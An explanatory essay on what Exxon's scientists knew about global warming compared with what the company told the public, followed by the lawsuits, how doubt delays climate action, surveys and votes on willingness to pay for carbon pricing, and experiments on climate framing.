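In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of global temperature dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

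The researchers compared each projection with the warming measured up to 2019. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate, meaning that they matched the measured warming within statistical uncertainty. Four of the six inaccurate projections forecast too little warming. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each emissions scenario, 10 of 12 were accurate (83 per cent). The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in models by academic and government scientists.

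They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no warming)

If a projection was for 0.25°C of warming in a decade and the world warms by 0.20°C, it scores 75 per cent (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20). The company's own models averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

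An executive in 1982 did not know that the projections would prove accurate, but could see how uncertain the company's scientists were. Their uncertainty was about 21 per cent either way, similar to that of outside researchers, and they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo set out a different public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, who led Exxon and then ExxonMobil, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's scientists had estimated in 1982 that the difference in temperature would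 be 1.3°C.

To check whether such statements were typical, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, classified 187 documents by what they said about the causes of climate change. About 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of ExxonMobil's advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion columns) in the *New York Times* did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

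ExxonMobil objected that this mixed up two companies. Most of the advertorials were Mobil's, and Mobil competed with Exxon until they merged in 1999, so a Mobil advertisement from 1997 is not evidence that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. The objection weakens the percentages but does not explain the 1988 memo, Raymond's statements or the merged company's own advertisements, which also promoted doubt. Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents are public, so others can check their work.

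### The Global Climate Coalition and the climate lobby

Companies also worked through shared organisations. The best known was the Global Climate Coalition, which American oil, coal, car and electricity interests formed in 1989 and closed in 2002. It publicly disputed the link between emissions and warming, but in a 1995 draft its technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", although they considered the amount of warming uncertain. The advisers also rejected the main arguments of climate sceptics in the draft, but the coalition left that part out of the final version.

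In 1998 a group that included an Exxon lobbyist drew up a communications plan at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. The group wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". Massachusetts, which is suing ExxonMobil, alleges that the company formed this group with a veteran of the tobacco industry's deception campaign.

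In 2018 the sociologist Robert Brulle used the reports that American lobbyists must file to estimate that organisations had spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, about 4 per cent of all lobbying spending. Electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and transport companies together outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by roughly ten to one. Spending peaked in 2009, when Congress was debating a national emissions trading system.

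These figures show who could afford access to Congress, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Some large utilities supported the 2009 bill because they owned nuclear plants or expected free allowances. Brulle's count also leaves out advertising, donations to think tanks and campaign contributions.

### Why doubt could delay action

People who treat climate change as a risk usually promise that their response will match the evidence. This reasonable promise gives opponents an easy way to postpone the response. They can point out that the evidence is still incomplete, which is always true, without having to show that warming is harmless. Since IPCC authors state their uncertainties openly, opponents could often quote the scientists themselves. Each year of delay also let companies earn more money from wells and power stations they had already built.

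How well a campaign to spread doubt works depends on how a government makes decisions. Suppose a measure costs $30 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if dangerous warming is under way. Scientists put the chance of that at 90 per cent, but a publicity campaign persuades ministers that it is only 50 per cent. The expected damage falls from $90 billion to $50 billion, which is still more than the measure costs. Ministers who weigh expected losses should therefore go ahead, while those who want to be 80 per cent sure before spending anything will wait.

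Doubt is most effective when people demand proof before acting, which is a poor way to manage risk. Negotiators of the 1992 climate convention tried to rule out that demand, writing that "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Politicians still demanded proof. In March 2001 George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when he decided against limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, though he also gave cost as a reason. About a year later the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of certainty at the centre of the debate, and to say "climate change" because it was less frightening than "global warming".

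### How companies adopted the word "risk"

From the early 2000s ExxonMobil gradually stopped disputing the science and turned to subtler language, as Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity* describes. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications*, used software to find words that were unusually common in one set of documents compared with another. They had 76 advertorials, 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Some of their counts were:

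| Term | Mobil advertorials, before the merger | ExxonMobil advertorials, after the merger | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 3 | 46 | 7 |
| "Climate risk" and similar phrases | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| "Demand" | 8 | 32 | 21 |

Mobil's advertorials used "climate change" three times as often as "global warming" before the merger, and the merged company's used it 34 times as often.

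Supran and Oreskes argue that the word "risk" let ExxonMobil appear to accept climate change without saying that it was already happening or that fossil fuels caused it. One advertisement referred to "addressing the risks posed by rising greenhouse gas emissions" but did not mention human-caused warming. According to DeSmog's *New Study Decodes ExxonMobil’s ‘Modern’ Climate Misinformation* (2021), "risk" was the word most closely linked to climate change in ExxonMobil's main environmental reports. The word "demand" suggested that consumers were responsible and that the company was only supplying what they wanted.

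The company's vocabulary clearly changed, but its motive is harder to establish. IPCC authors were adopting the word "risk" in the same years, and investors had begun to ask companies about climate risk. Most of the internal documents are also older than the advertorials, so some of the difference may reflect changes in common usage. Even so, the company could talk about risk without promising to produce less oil.

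### Four arguments for delay

Someone who accepts that climate change is real can still argue against doing much about it. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, identified 12 such arguments and sorted them into four groups:

| Type of argument | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Someone else should act first | BP ran a campaign inviting people to work out their own carbon footprint |
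| Promote partial solutions | Modest or future measures are enough | The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, called the industry "part of the solution" |
| Stress the downsides | Climate policy will hurt people more than it helps | A Massachusetts oil lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| Surrender | It is too late or too difficult | A *New York Times* opinion writer called ending carbon waste within ten years "scarcely imaginable" |

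Lamb and colleagues drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it using news articles and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. The list shows that people make these arguments, but not how often they make them or how many people the arguments persuade.

They also acknowledge that the arguments can be partly true and that people may make them in good faith. A country that cuts emissions alone does risk helping free-riders, and a fuel tax can hurt poor families. Someone making the argument honestly would go on to propose a remedy, such as a rebate for those families. Supporters of climate action can cause delay too. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) gives the example of people who insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps.

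New evidence from Massachusetts bears on the second type of argument. ExxonMobil advertised its research into algae fuel for years. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) quotes Joseph Weissman, a scientist on the project, who testified that the claims in a company press release about it were "patently false" and that he had told the company so. Regunberg is a critic of ExxonMobil, and Weissman's testimony is one person's account. But the testimony is in a court filing, and *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state's filings include other previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

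### The lawsuits and the companies' defence

American cities, counties and states have been suing oil companies over climate change in state courts since 2017. Most claim that the companies deceived the public and should help pay for the damage. None of these cases had reached trial by August 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. Yoder (2026), in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*, describes a wrongful-death suit as one of the cases moving towards trial.

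ExxonMobil has long maintained that its old documents were consistent with its public positions, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. In court, the companies have relied more on arguments about jurisdiction. In the Massachusetts case, ExxonMobil (2020) argued that a federal court should hear the suit and promptly dismiss it. Six years later, the two sides were still litigating in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026).

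In a related case that did go to trial, New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the risks of climate change, and lost in December 2019. The judge stressed that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change, so the verdict did not settle whether the company had deceived the public.

On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard an appeal by ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor against a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought in 2018. The companies argue that only federal law can deal with emissions that cross state borders, and that letting juries impose "ruinous liability" on them would be "a recipe for disaster". Boulder replies that its suit concerns deception and local harm and would not regulate emissions. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil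 Companies*, reports that the ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed.

The justices also asked whether they had the authority to hear the case yet, so they may not settle the main question. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open after the hearing. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027. Republicans in Congress have proposed a law that would shield the companies from climate liability altogether.

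A month after the hearing, a judge in Oregon let Multnomah County's suit go ahead. OPB's *Multnomah County’s billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial* (2026) puts the claim at nearly $52 billion. According to Multnomah County (2026), the judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss because the suit was about alleged misrepresentation, and emissions were only part of the cause of the harm. The judge has not ruled on whether the companies deceived anyone. If the case reaches trial, the county will have to show that deception increased fossil fuel sales and contributed to its losses, which is close to showing how much delay the industry caused.

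### How much delay the industry caused

If Supran and colleagues are right that Exxon knew as much as government scientists, then governments had the same knowledge. Exxon did not keep the basic science secret, and its researchers published some of it. Its campaign could still make voters and politicians less confident in that science, and lobbyists could influence particular votes.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on one such vote, over the American emissions trading bill of 2009–10. They used changes in share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with its spending on lobbying. They concluded in 2019 that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. The estimate depends on a statistical model of a single bill and covers lobbying by companies of all kinds,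 not just fossil fuel producers. If it is roughly right, lobbying substantially hurt the bill's chances, but the bill would have had about a 45 per cent chance of failing without it.

There is also some direct evidence that the industry influenced the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. Briefing notes for an American official who met the Global Climate Coalition in June 2001 said that Bush had rejected the protocol "in part, based on input from you". The notes may overstate the coalition's influence, because officials tend to flatter their guests. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition had lobbied for that position, but the unanimous vote suggests that the objections already had wide support.

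Opposition also came from people the oil companies did not control. The United Mine Workers, the American coal miners' union, campaigned against Kyoto to protect its members' jobs. In France, weeks of mass protests over fuel prices led the government to abandon a planned fuel tax increase in December 2018. The same month, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. State-owned companies produce more than half the world's oil, and their governments would have had good reason to resist limits even if ExxonMobil had told the public everything it knew.

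Restraint has been weaker in some countries with large fossil fuel industries, as one would expect if organised opposition mattered. Australia, Canada and the United States are large producers and have all reversed major climate policies, while Sweden, which produces almost no fossil fuel, kept its carbon tax. But Norway, one of Europe's largest oil and gas producers, has taxed carbon since 1991, including emissions from its offshore platforms. Countries with large fossil fuel industries also have more workers and voters who could lose from climate policy, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the companies' influence.

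*Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment*, a 2025 book by more than 100 researchers, lists electric utilities, livestock producers, public relations firms and governments as opponents of climate action, as well as oil companies. Because the opposition was so broad, less of the delay can be attributed to one industry's campaign to cast doubt on the science. That campaign probably delayed action in the United States by several years and thereby weakened international agreements, but high costs and disputes over who should pay would probably have kept restraint rare without it.

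### Whether emergency language would have resisted doubt better

Once people accept that there is an emergency, those who ask for more evidence can seem reckless. This makes manufactured doubt less effective than it is when people see the danger as a risk, but it also weakens justified doubt. In 2003, for example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist.

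Campaigners would first have had to win that acceptance. Emergency language might have given the industry an easier target in the 1990s, when the evidence was thinner and the industry was openly disputing it, because a claim that survival is at stake is easier to attack than a claim about probabilities. In 1997 Raymond mocked "prophets of doom" who, he said, had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. The advertorials that Supran and Oreskes studied used words such as "doomsday", "hype" and "scare" 11 times, while the internal documents never used them.

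Emergency language would also have done little against the four later arguments for delay, because they all accept that climate change is real. A person can believe in the emergency and still say that China should act first. Emergency language may even make surrender more tempting, since a deadline that passes without action suggests that it is too late. Opponents can also point to a different emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American Petroleum Institute called for more oil and gas production in the name of energy security.

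Shifting the burden of proof to the industry might have worked better than either framing. Drug companies must show regulators that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, even when no one has declared an emergency. Under that rule, doubts about safety delay the product rather than restrictions on it. The rule would have been very hard to apply to coal and oil, because the economy already depended on them when scientists recognised the danger.

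## Public concern and willingness to pay

Decades of manufactured doubt did not stop people from worrying about climate change. In 2026, 44 per cent of American adults told Gallup that they worried about it "a great deal", close to the record of 46 per cent in 2020 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). In a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, about three-quarters or more of respondents in every country called climate change an important problem (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024, *Fighting Climate Change*).

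But people can worry about a problem and still give other problems priority. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC, 2025), 47 per cent of Americans said climate policy was very or extremely important to them personally, compared with 78 per cent for the economy and 80 per cent for health care.

### What people say they would pay

The most hopeful figure on willingness to pay comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, in which 69 per cent of respondents across 125 countries said they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, according to Carbon Brief.

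American polls are less encouraging. AP-NORC and EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, have asked about monthly charges since 2016. Research Co. (2026) asked about higher taxes without specifying an amount, while Napolitan News Service (2026) let voters choose the amount.

| Survey | Date and sample | What people would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Climate Change Survey | 2021–22, about 130,000 people in 125 countries | 1% of household income every month | 69% willing |
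| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | 2021–22, 40,680 people in 20 countries | A carbon tax, with the revenue returned in cash | 37% support in high-income countries, 59% in middle-income ones |
| AP-NORC | September 2025, 3,154 US adults | $1 to $100 a month in higher energy bills | 38% support at $1, 22% at $100 |
| Research Co. | April 2026, US adults | Higher taxes, with no sum named | 58% definitely or probably willing |
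| Napolitan News Service | April 2026, 1,000 registered US voters | A yearly sum of their own choice | 38% nothing, 31% $50 or $100 |

The AP-NORC question described a carbon fee that Congress might impose, and each person saw only one of six amounts:

| Monthly charge | Support, 2021 | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 | Oppose, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52% | 45% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 35% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
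| $20 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 42% |
| $40 | 32% | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| $75 | 27% | 25% | 18% | 53% |
| $100 | 31% | 25% | 22% | 47% |

Only about 500 people saw each amount in 2025, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. Chance probably explains why $100 appears more popular than $75.

In 2025, support fell by only 16 points when the monthly charge rose from $1 to $100, and 40 per cent opposed even the $1 charge. Few households would notice a dollar a month, so many of these opponents were probably rejecting the law itself or the politicians behind it. Some of those who accepted $100 may likewise have been expressing approval without thinking hard about the cost.

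This pattern also explains how EPIC could report that Americans were willing to pay about $30 a month on average in 2025, although fewer than half supported any charge. If a fifth of people would pay $100 a month and everyone else nothing, the average would be $20. But a law needs majority support, however much a minority would pay.

EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* puts average willingness to pay in 2026 at about $29 a month, the lowest in a decade after adjusting for inflation. The long-term comparison is uncertain because the survey question gained a "neither" option in 2021. Before then, as Energy Central's *Hope Turns to Despair in the Same Poll* points out, people could vote only for or against a monthly fee. Energy Central considers the change immaterial, but 22 to 31 per cent of respondents chose "neither" in 2025, and some of them would otherwise have voted yes.

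### Why the answers differ so widely

Suppose an American household earns $84,000 a year, which is close to the median. One per cent of its income is:

0.01 × $84,000 ÷ 12 = $70 a month

In the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income. Only 18 per cent of Americans supported a charge of $75 a month. Excluding those who answered "neither" raises that to 25 per cent. When voters surveyed by Napolitan chose their own amount, about 7 per cent picked $1,000 or $2,500 a year. Americans may be less willing than people in other rich countries, but the wording probably matters too, because 1 per cent of income sounds smaller than a monthly charge of $75.

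The 1 per cent question is also about a contribution and does not mention a government or a tax. Someone who says yes can imagine the money going to whatever they think would work. The AP-NORC question mentions Congress and higher prices for petrol, heating and electricity, which gives people more to object to.

People also tend to promise more in a survey than they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, on many subjects besides climate, that compared promises with real payments. The typical promise was about 1.35 times the real payment, and some were many times larger. All the polls above ask about hypothetical payments, but the bias is probably worse when a question sounds like an appeal to conscience and names no dollar amount.

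The answers still predict donations to some extent. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues entered their respondents in a lottery for $100 and asked what share of any winnings they would donate to fight deforestation. Those who expressed more support for climate policies were only slightly more likely to donate.

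Support also depends on who appears to pay. In a 2026 AP-NORC and EPIC poll, 62 per cent of Americans said companies should pay a carbon tax, but most rejected a monthly fee on their own energy use. Companies would pass much of the tax on to their customers, so the two policies could cost a household similar amounts. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that, in the same poll, about two-thirds said oil companies, other large businesses and the federal government had a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change. Only about four in ten said the same of individuals, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but down from 50 per cent in 2019.

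Measures with less visible costs attract support from both parties. The Program for Public Consultation's *In Battleground States and Districts, People Agree on What To Do* (2026) reports that majorities of Democrats and Republicans favour tax incentives for clean energy and stricter fuel economy rules for new cars. Such rules can raise the price of a car, but the increase is not listed separately on the receipt.

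### Votes on carbon taxes

Washington State held the first American referendums on a carbon tax. The 2016 proposal would have returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax, and 59 per cent of voters rejected it. The 2018 proposal would have spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects. Oil companies funded most of the campaign against it, which cost about $31 million, and 57 per cent voted no.

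Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the results across the state's precincts. Expected energy costs explained part of the opposition, but ideology, measured by how each precinct voted on other ballot proposals, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between precincts. Conservatives preferred the version that cut other taxes, and liberals preferred the one that spent the money on green projects. A government that changes how it uses the revenue to win over one group may therefore lose the other. Anderson and colleagues forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass either proposal, and warned that polls showing majority support for a carbon tax can mislead.

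Washington's legislature later adopted an emissions trading system without a referendum. It started in 2023 and pushed up petrol prices, and opponents forced a vote on repeal in November 2024. About 62 per cent voted to keep the system, although voters had refused to introduce a carbon price in the two earlier referendums. By then the system was paying for buses, ferries and other projects that voters could see, and supporters warned that repeal would end them. Voters may also prefer to leave things as they are, since they answered no in all three referendums.

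Switzerland voted twice on climate laws within two years:

- In June 2021, 51.6 per cent rejected a law that would have raised the maximum carbon levy on heating fuel, taxed airline tickets and let fuel importers add up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol. The government would have returned more than half of the money from the heating and airline charges.
- In June 2023, 59.1 per cent accepted a law with a target of net zero by 2050 and 3.2 billion francs in subsidies for new heating systems and cleaner industry. It contained no new taxes.

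The contrast between the two Swiss votes fits the polls, since voters rejected a visible charge and accepted a distant target with subsidies. But Russia had cut Europe's gas supplies between the two votes, which gave the Swiss another reason to replace their gas and oil boilers. The 2023 vote is also weak evidence that voters were willing to pay, because the subsidies came from the general budget.

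In surveys, people often say that the rich should pay for climate policy, but in November 2025 about 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs that would have funded climate measures. Opponents had argued that wealthy families would leave the country.

### The yellow vests and the rebate that few believed in

France's carbon tax started at €7 a tonne in 2014 and reached €44.60 by 2018. The yellow vest fuel protests that year stopped a planned rise to €86.20 by 2022.

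In early 2019, while the protests continued, the economists Douenne and Fabre asked more than 3,000 people about a different policy. It would have added €50 a tonne to the carbon tax and returned all the money to adults in equal payments of €110 a year. Petrol would have cost 11 cents more per litre, so an adult who bought less than 1,000 litres a year would have gained money, not counting any extra heating costs. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel than rich ones, but they buy less of it, so equal payments leave most of them better off.

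Douenne and Fabre estimated from household budget data that 70 per cent of households would gain from the policy. Only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would, and only 10 per cent approved of the policy. Only 17 per cent thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

Douenne and Fabre showed that these beliefs influenced support by randomly varying which income groups would receive the payment, so that some people qualified while others with the same income did not. People who became convinced that they would gain were 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and those who became convinced that it would reduce emissions were 40 points more likely to support it.

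Respondents were hard to convince, however. They accepted bad news about the policy but tended to dismiss good news, especially if they already opposed it. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, the full study (2022), describes the effect of information on beliefs as small and suggests that distrust, uncertainty or a wish to defend an existing opinion could explain this. The timing also matters. Surveys before and after the protests found that about half of French people accepted some increase in the carbon tax, although the surveys did not specify the amount.

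Actual rebates have not removed the distrust. Switzerland returns most of its heating fuel levy, but people receive their share as a discount on their health insurance, which is easy to miss. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research by Matto Mildenberger and others, who found that people in Switzerland and Canada underestimated their rebates. Telling them the true amount barely changed Swiss opinion and made Canadians, especially Conservatives, less supportive of the tax. Canada later ended its fuel charge despite the rebates.

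Other uses of the money are more popular. In the high-income countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, support for a carbon tax depended heavily on what the government did with the revenue:

| Use of the revenue | Support |
|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63% |
| Lower personal income taxes | 57% |
| Cash for the poorest households | 54% |
| Equal cash payments to all households | 38% |

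A new railway line funded by a carbon tax is a visible benefit, and it gives drivers an alternative to paying the tax. People with good public transport were more likely to support climate policies in most of the 20 countries. But spending the revenue on infrastructure leaves less to compensate households directly, so many families may lose more money under this popular form of the tax than under a less popular one that returns more of the revenue to them.

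### Whether people underestimate one another

People who would pay if others did may refuse because they expect others to refuse. Suppose 69 out of 100 neighbours would contribute to a flood wall if they expected at least half of the group to contribute. If everyone believes only 43 are willing, nobody contributes, but all 69 would if they learned the true number.

Those numbers come from the Global Climate Change Survey. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would give 1 per cent of their income, but 69 per cent said they would. Our World in Data notes that the average guess was too low in every country. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026 Volume I Toplines* (2026) again found that Americans underestimated how much others cared about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026)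 describes a Pew survey in which only about a quarter of respondents thought the world was equipped to meet the challenge.

In the Global Climate Change Survey, for each additional percentage point of people they expected to be willing to pay, respondents were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If expectations caused all of that difference, correcting people's 26-point underestimate of others' willingness would raise willingness by about 12 points, from 69 to 81 per cent. But people also judge others by themselves, so their own willingness probably explains some of what they expect of others.

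Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an American experiment that provides better evidence of cause. Researchers told people how many of their fellow citizens tried to fight climate change or thought that others should, and those who had underestimated the numbers became more willing to act themselves. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that they would vote for a tax, or that the effect would last through a campaign in which opponents told them the opposite.

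The size of the misperception is also uncertain. The survey compared people's guesses with what others said they would pay, not with what they would actually pay. If many of the 69 per cent would change their minds when asked for the money, a guess of 43 per cent might be quite realistic. A campaign that advertised the higher figure could then backfire once people saw how few of their neighbours contributed.

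### Concern, willingness or distrust

Across the 20 countries, people's support for particular climate policies depended on whether they thought a policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poor households and whether their own household would lose. Concern about climate change did not significantly predict support, so too little concern does not seem to be the main obstacle. More alarming language could therefore raise concern without winning many votes for a carbon tax, though it might still move climate change up people's list of priorities.

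Limited willingness to pay is a more serious obstacle. If the United States charged the world's average carbon price of $21 a tonne on all its emissions (17.6 tonnes per person), and companies passed on the full cost, a household of 2.5 people would pay:

$21 × 17.6 × 2.5 ÷ 12 = about $77 a month

That is close to the $75 charge that only 18 per cent of Americans supported, and many economists recommend a much higher carbon price.

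If the government returned the money, the average household would get back roughly what it paid. But a household that does not believe in the rebate would still see a bill of $77. Distrust can make a tax with a small net cost look like a large sacrifice, and in France it probably did more than meanness or indifference to turn people against the carbon tax.

Distrust cannot explain all of the resistance, because some measures have net costs. A family that must replace a working gas boiler with a more expensive heat pump may trust the government completely and still not want to pay.

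## Experiments on wording and on shared danger

Polls cannot show whether a different description of climate change would make people more willing to pay, because everyone has already heard several. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by choosing at random which description each person reads. If 1,000 people are split at random, and 500 read that climate change is a risk while 500 read that it is an emergency, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording. By contrast, council records are hard to interpret because councils choose for themselves whether to declare an emergency.

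Other researchers have studied incentives rather than wording. They give a group real money, and everyone loses much of it unless the members together pay enough to avoid a danger.

### Health, jobs or security as the reason to act

Campaigners have long hoped that people who ignore climate risk would accept climate policy for another reason. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Each participant read a text that justified cutting emissions as a way to lower climate risk, create new technology and jobs, strengthen communities or improve health. Participants then reported their support for climate policy, their plans to change their behaviour and their readiness to act as environmentally minded citizens.

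None of the alternatives did reliably better than climate risk. The differences were small and not statistically significant, even among sceptics. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the largest apparent effects were negative. Only a few hundred people can have read each text, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument, since promoting a new one takes time and attention for an uncertain gain. But none of the texts described an emergency, so the experiments compared climate risk only with milder arguments.

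In December 2010, a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans read an article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. But the difference in hope was only marginally significant, and readers who were already alarmed about climate change found slightly more hope in the security article.

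About 31 per cent of the sample doubted or dismissed climate change. The two sentences that angered these readers most were about security. One cited a Pentagon report, and the other called efforts to limit warming a "win-win" for the climate and the country's safety. These readers may have resented seeing a cause they valued used to promote one they rejected. The result counts against the idea that security language can win over American sceptics, although the experiment measured feelings, not votes or support for a tax.

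Outside the laboratory, a message also competes with opposing messages. McCright and colleagues (2016) therefore tested four positive arguments, including ones about health and national security, alongside a message that denied climate change. The positive arguments had little or no effect, while the denial lowered belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Experiments that leave out opposing messages probably overstate the effect of framing.

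### "Emergency" and "crisis" as single words

The effect of the word "emergency" is easier to isolate. For *Upping the ante*, Feldman and Hart (2021) wrote mock Twitter news posts that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The posts reported on the damage, action against it or both. According to the New Statesman (2021), 2,333 people took part, or about 260 for each of the nine combinations of term and topic.

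Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, confidence in collective action, support for policies or intended political action. People found posts that used "emergency" slightly less credible and newsworthy. The subject of the posts mattered more than the term. News about damage raised fear and weakened people's belief that action could work.

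Other studies are no more encouraging for emergency language. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* tested such terms in Taiwan in 2020, and Grist, an environmental news site, reports that "climate crisis" backfired there among conservatives. Feldman and Hart found no such split. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin compared responses to five terms among more than 5,000 Americans. "Climate change" and "global warming" were more familiar than "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and caused more concern. Canada's National Observer (2024) described the findings as consistent with the 2021 experiment.

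Danielle Goldwert and colleagues then compared ten terms among 6,132 people in 63 countries and found that none changed willingness to act. In *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*, written for the British Psychological Society, Young (2025) drew the same conclusion from recent research.

These experiments are good evidence that swapping one word for another achieves little. They are much weaker evidence about a real emergency, in which leaders ask for exceptional measures, because participants saw an unfamiliar phrase in a mock post for a few seconds and nobody asked them for anything. The experiments were also too short to show whether hearing "emergency" for years builds support or makes some people stop listening.

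### Belief, support and effort

A longer message might have more effect than a single word. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed the exercises, each meant to take no more than five minutes on average. A comparison group read a passage of literature instead.

Everyone then answered questions about their climate beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a climate message on social media. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a tedious task of picking out certain numbers. Each page they completed paid for one tree, up to eight.

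| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making the danger feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a message | A frightening account of the consequences | +12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted (0–8) | None | No increase, and a decrease after several exercises |

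The frightening account came closest to emergency language. It did best at persuading people to share a message, which takes one click, but it lowered the number of trees they planted. It also reduced support for climate policy among people with a weak or moderate belief in climate change. A campaign that measured its success by shares could therefore fail to notice that it was losing support among the people it most needed to persuade.

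Tree planting probably fell partly because the exercises that reduced it were also the longest, and people may set aside only so many minutes for a survey. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the exercises' length, some still reduced tree planting, while five others appeared to increase it. Vivid accounts of the damage may also have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

One exercise corrected people's underestimate of how many others cared about climate change, but it had no effect on beliefs, support for policies or willingness to share. The result of the American experiment, in which similar information made people more willing to act, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

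Average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and policy support about 72, which left limited room for either to rise. Even so, 2.6 points is a small gain. In the surveys by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, changing how a government would spend carbon tax revenue moved support by up to 25 percentage points, though on a different scale.

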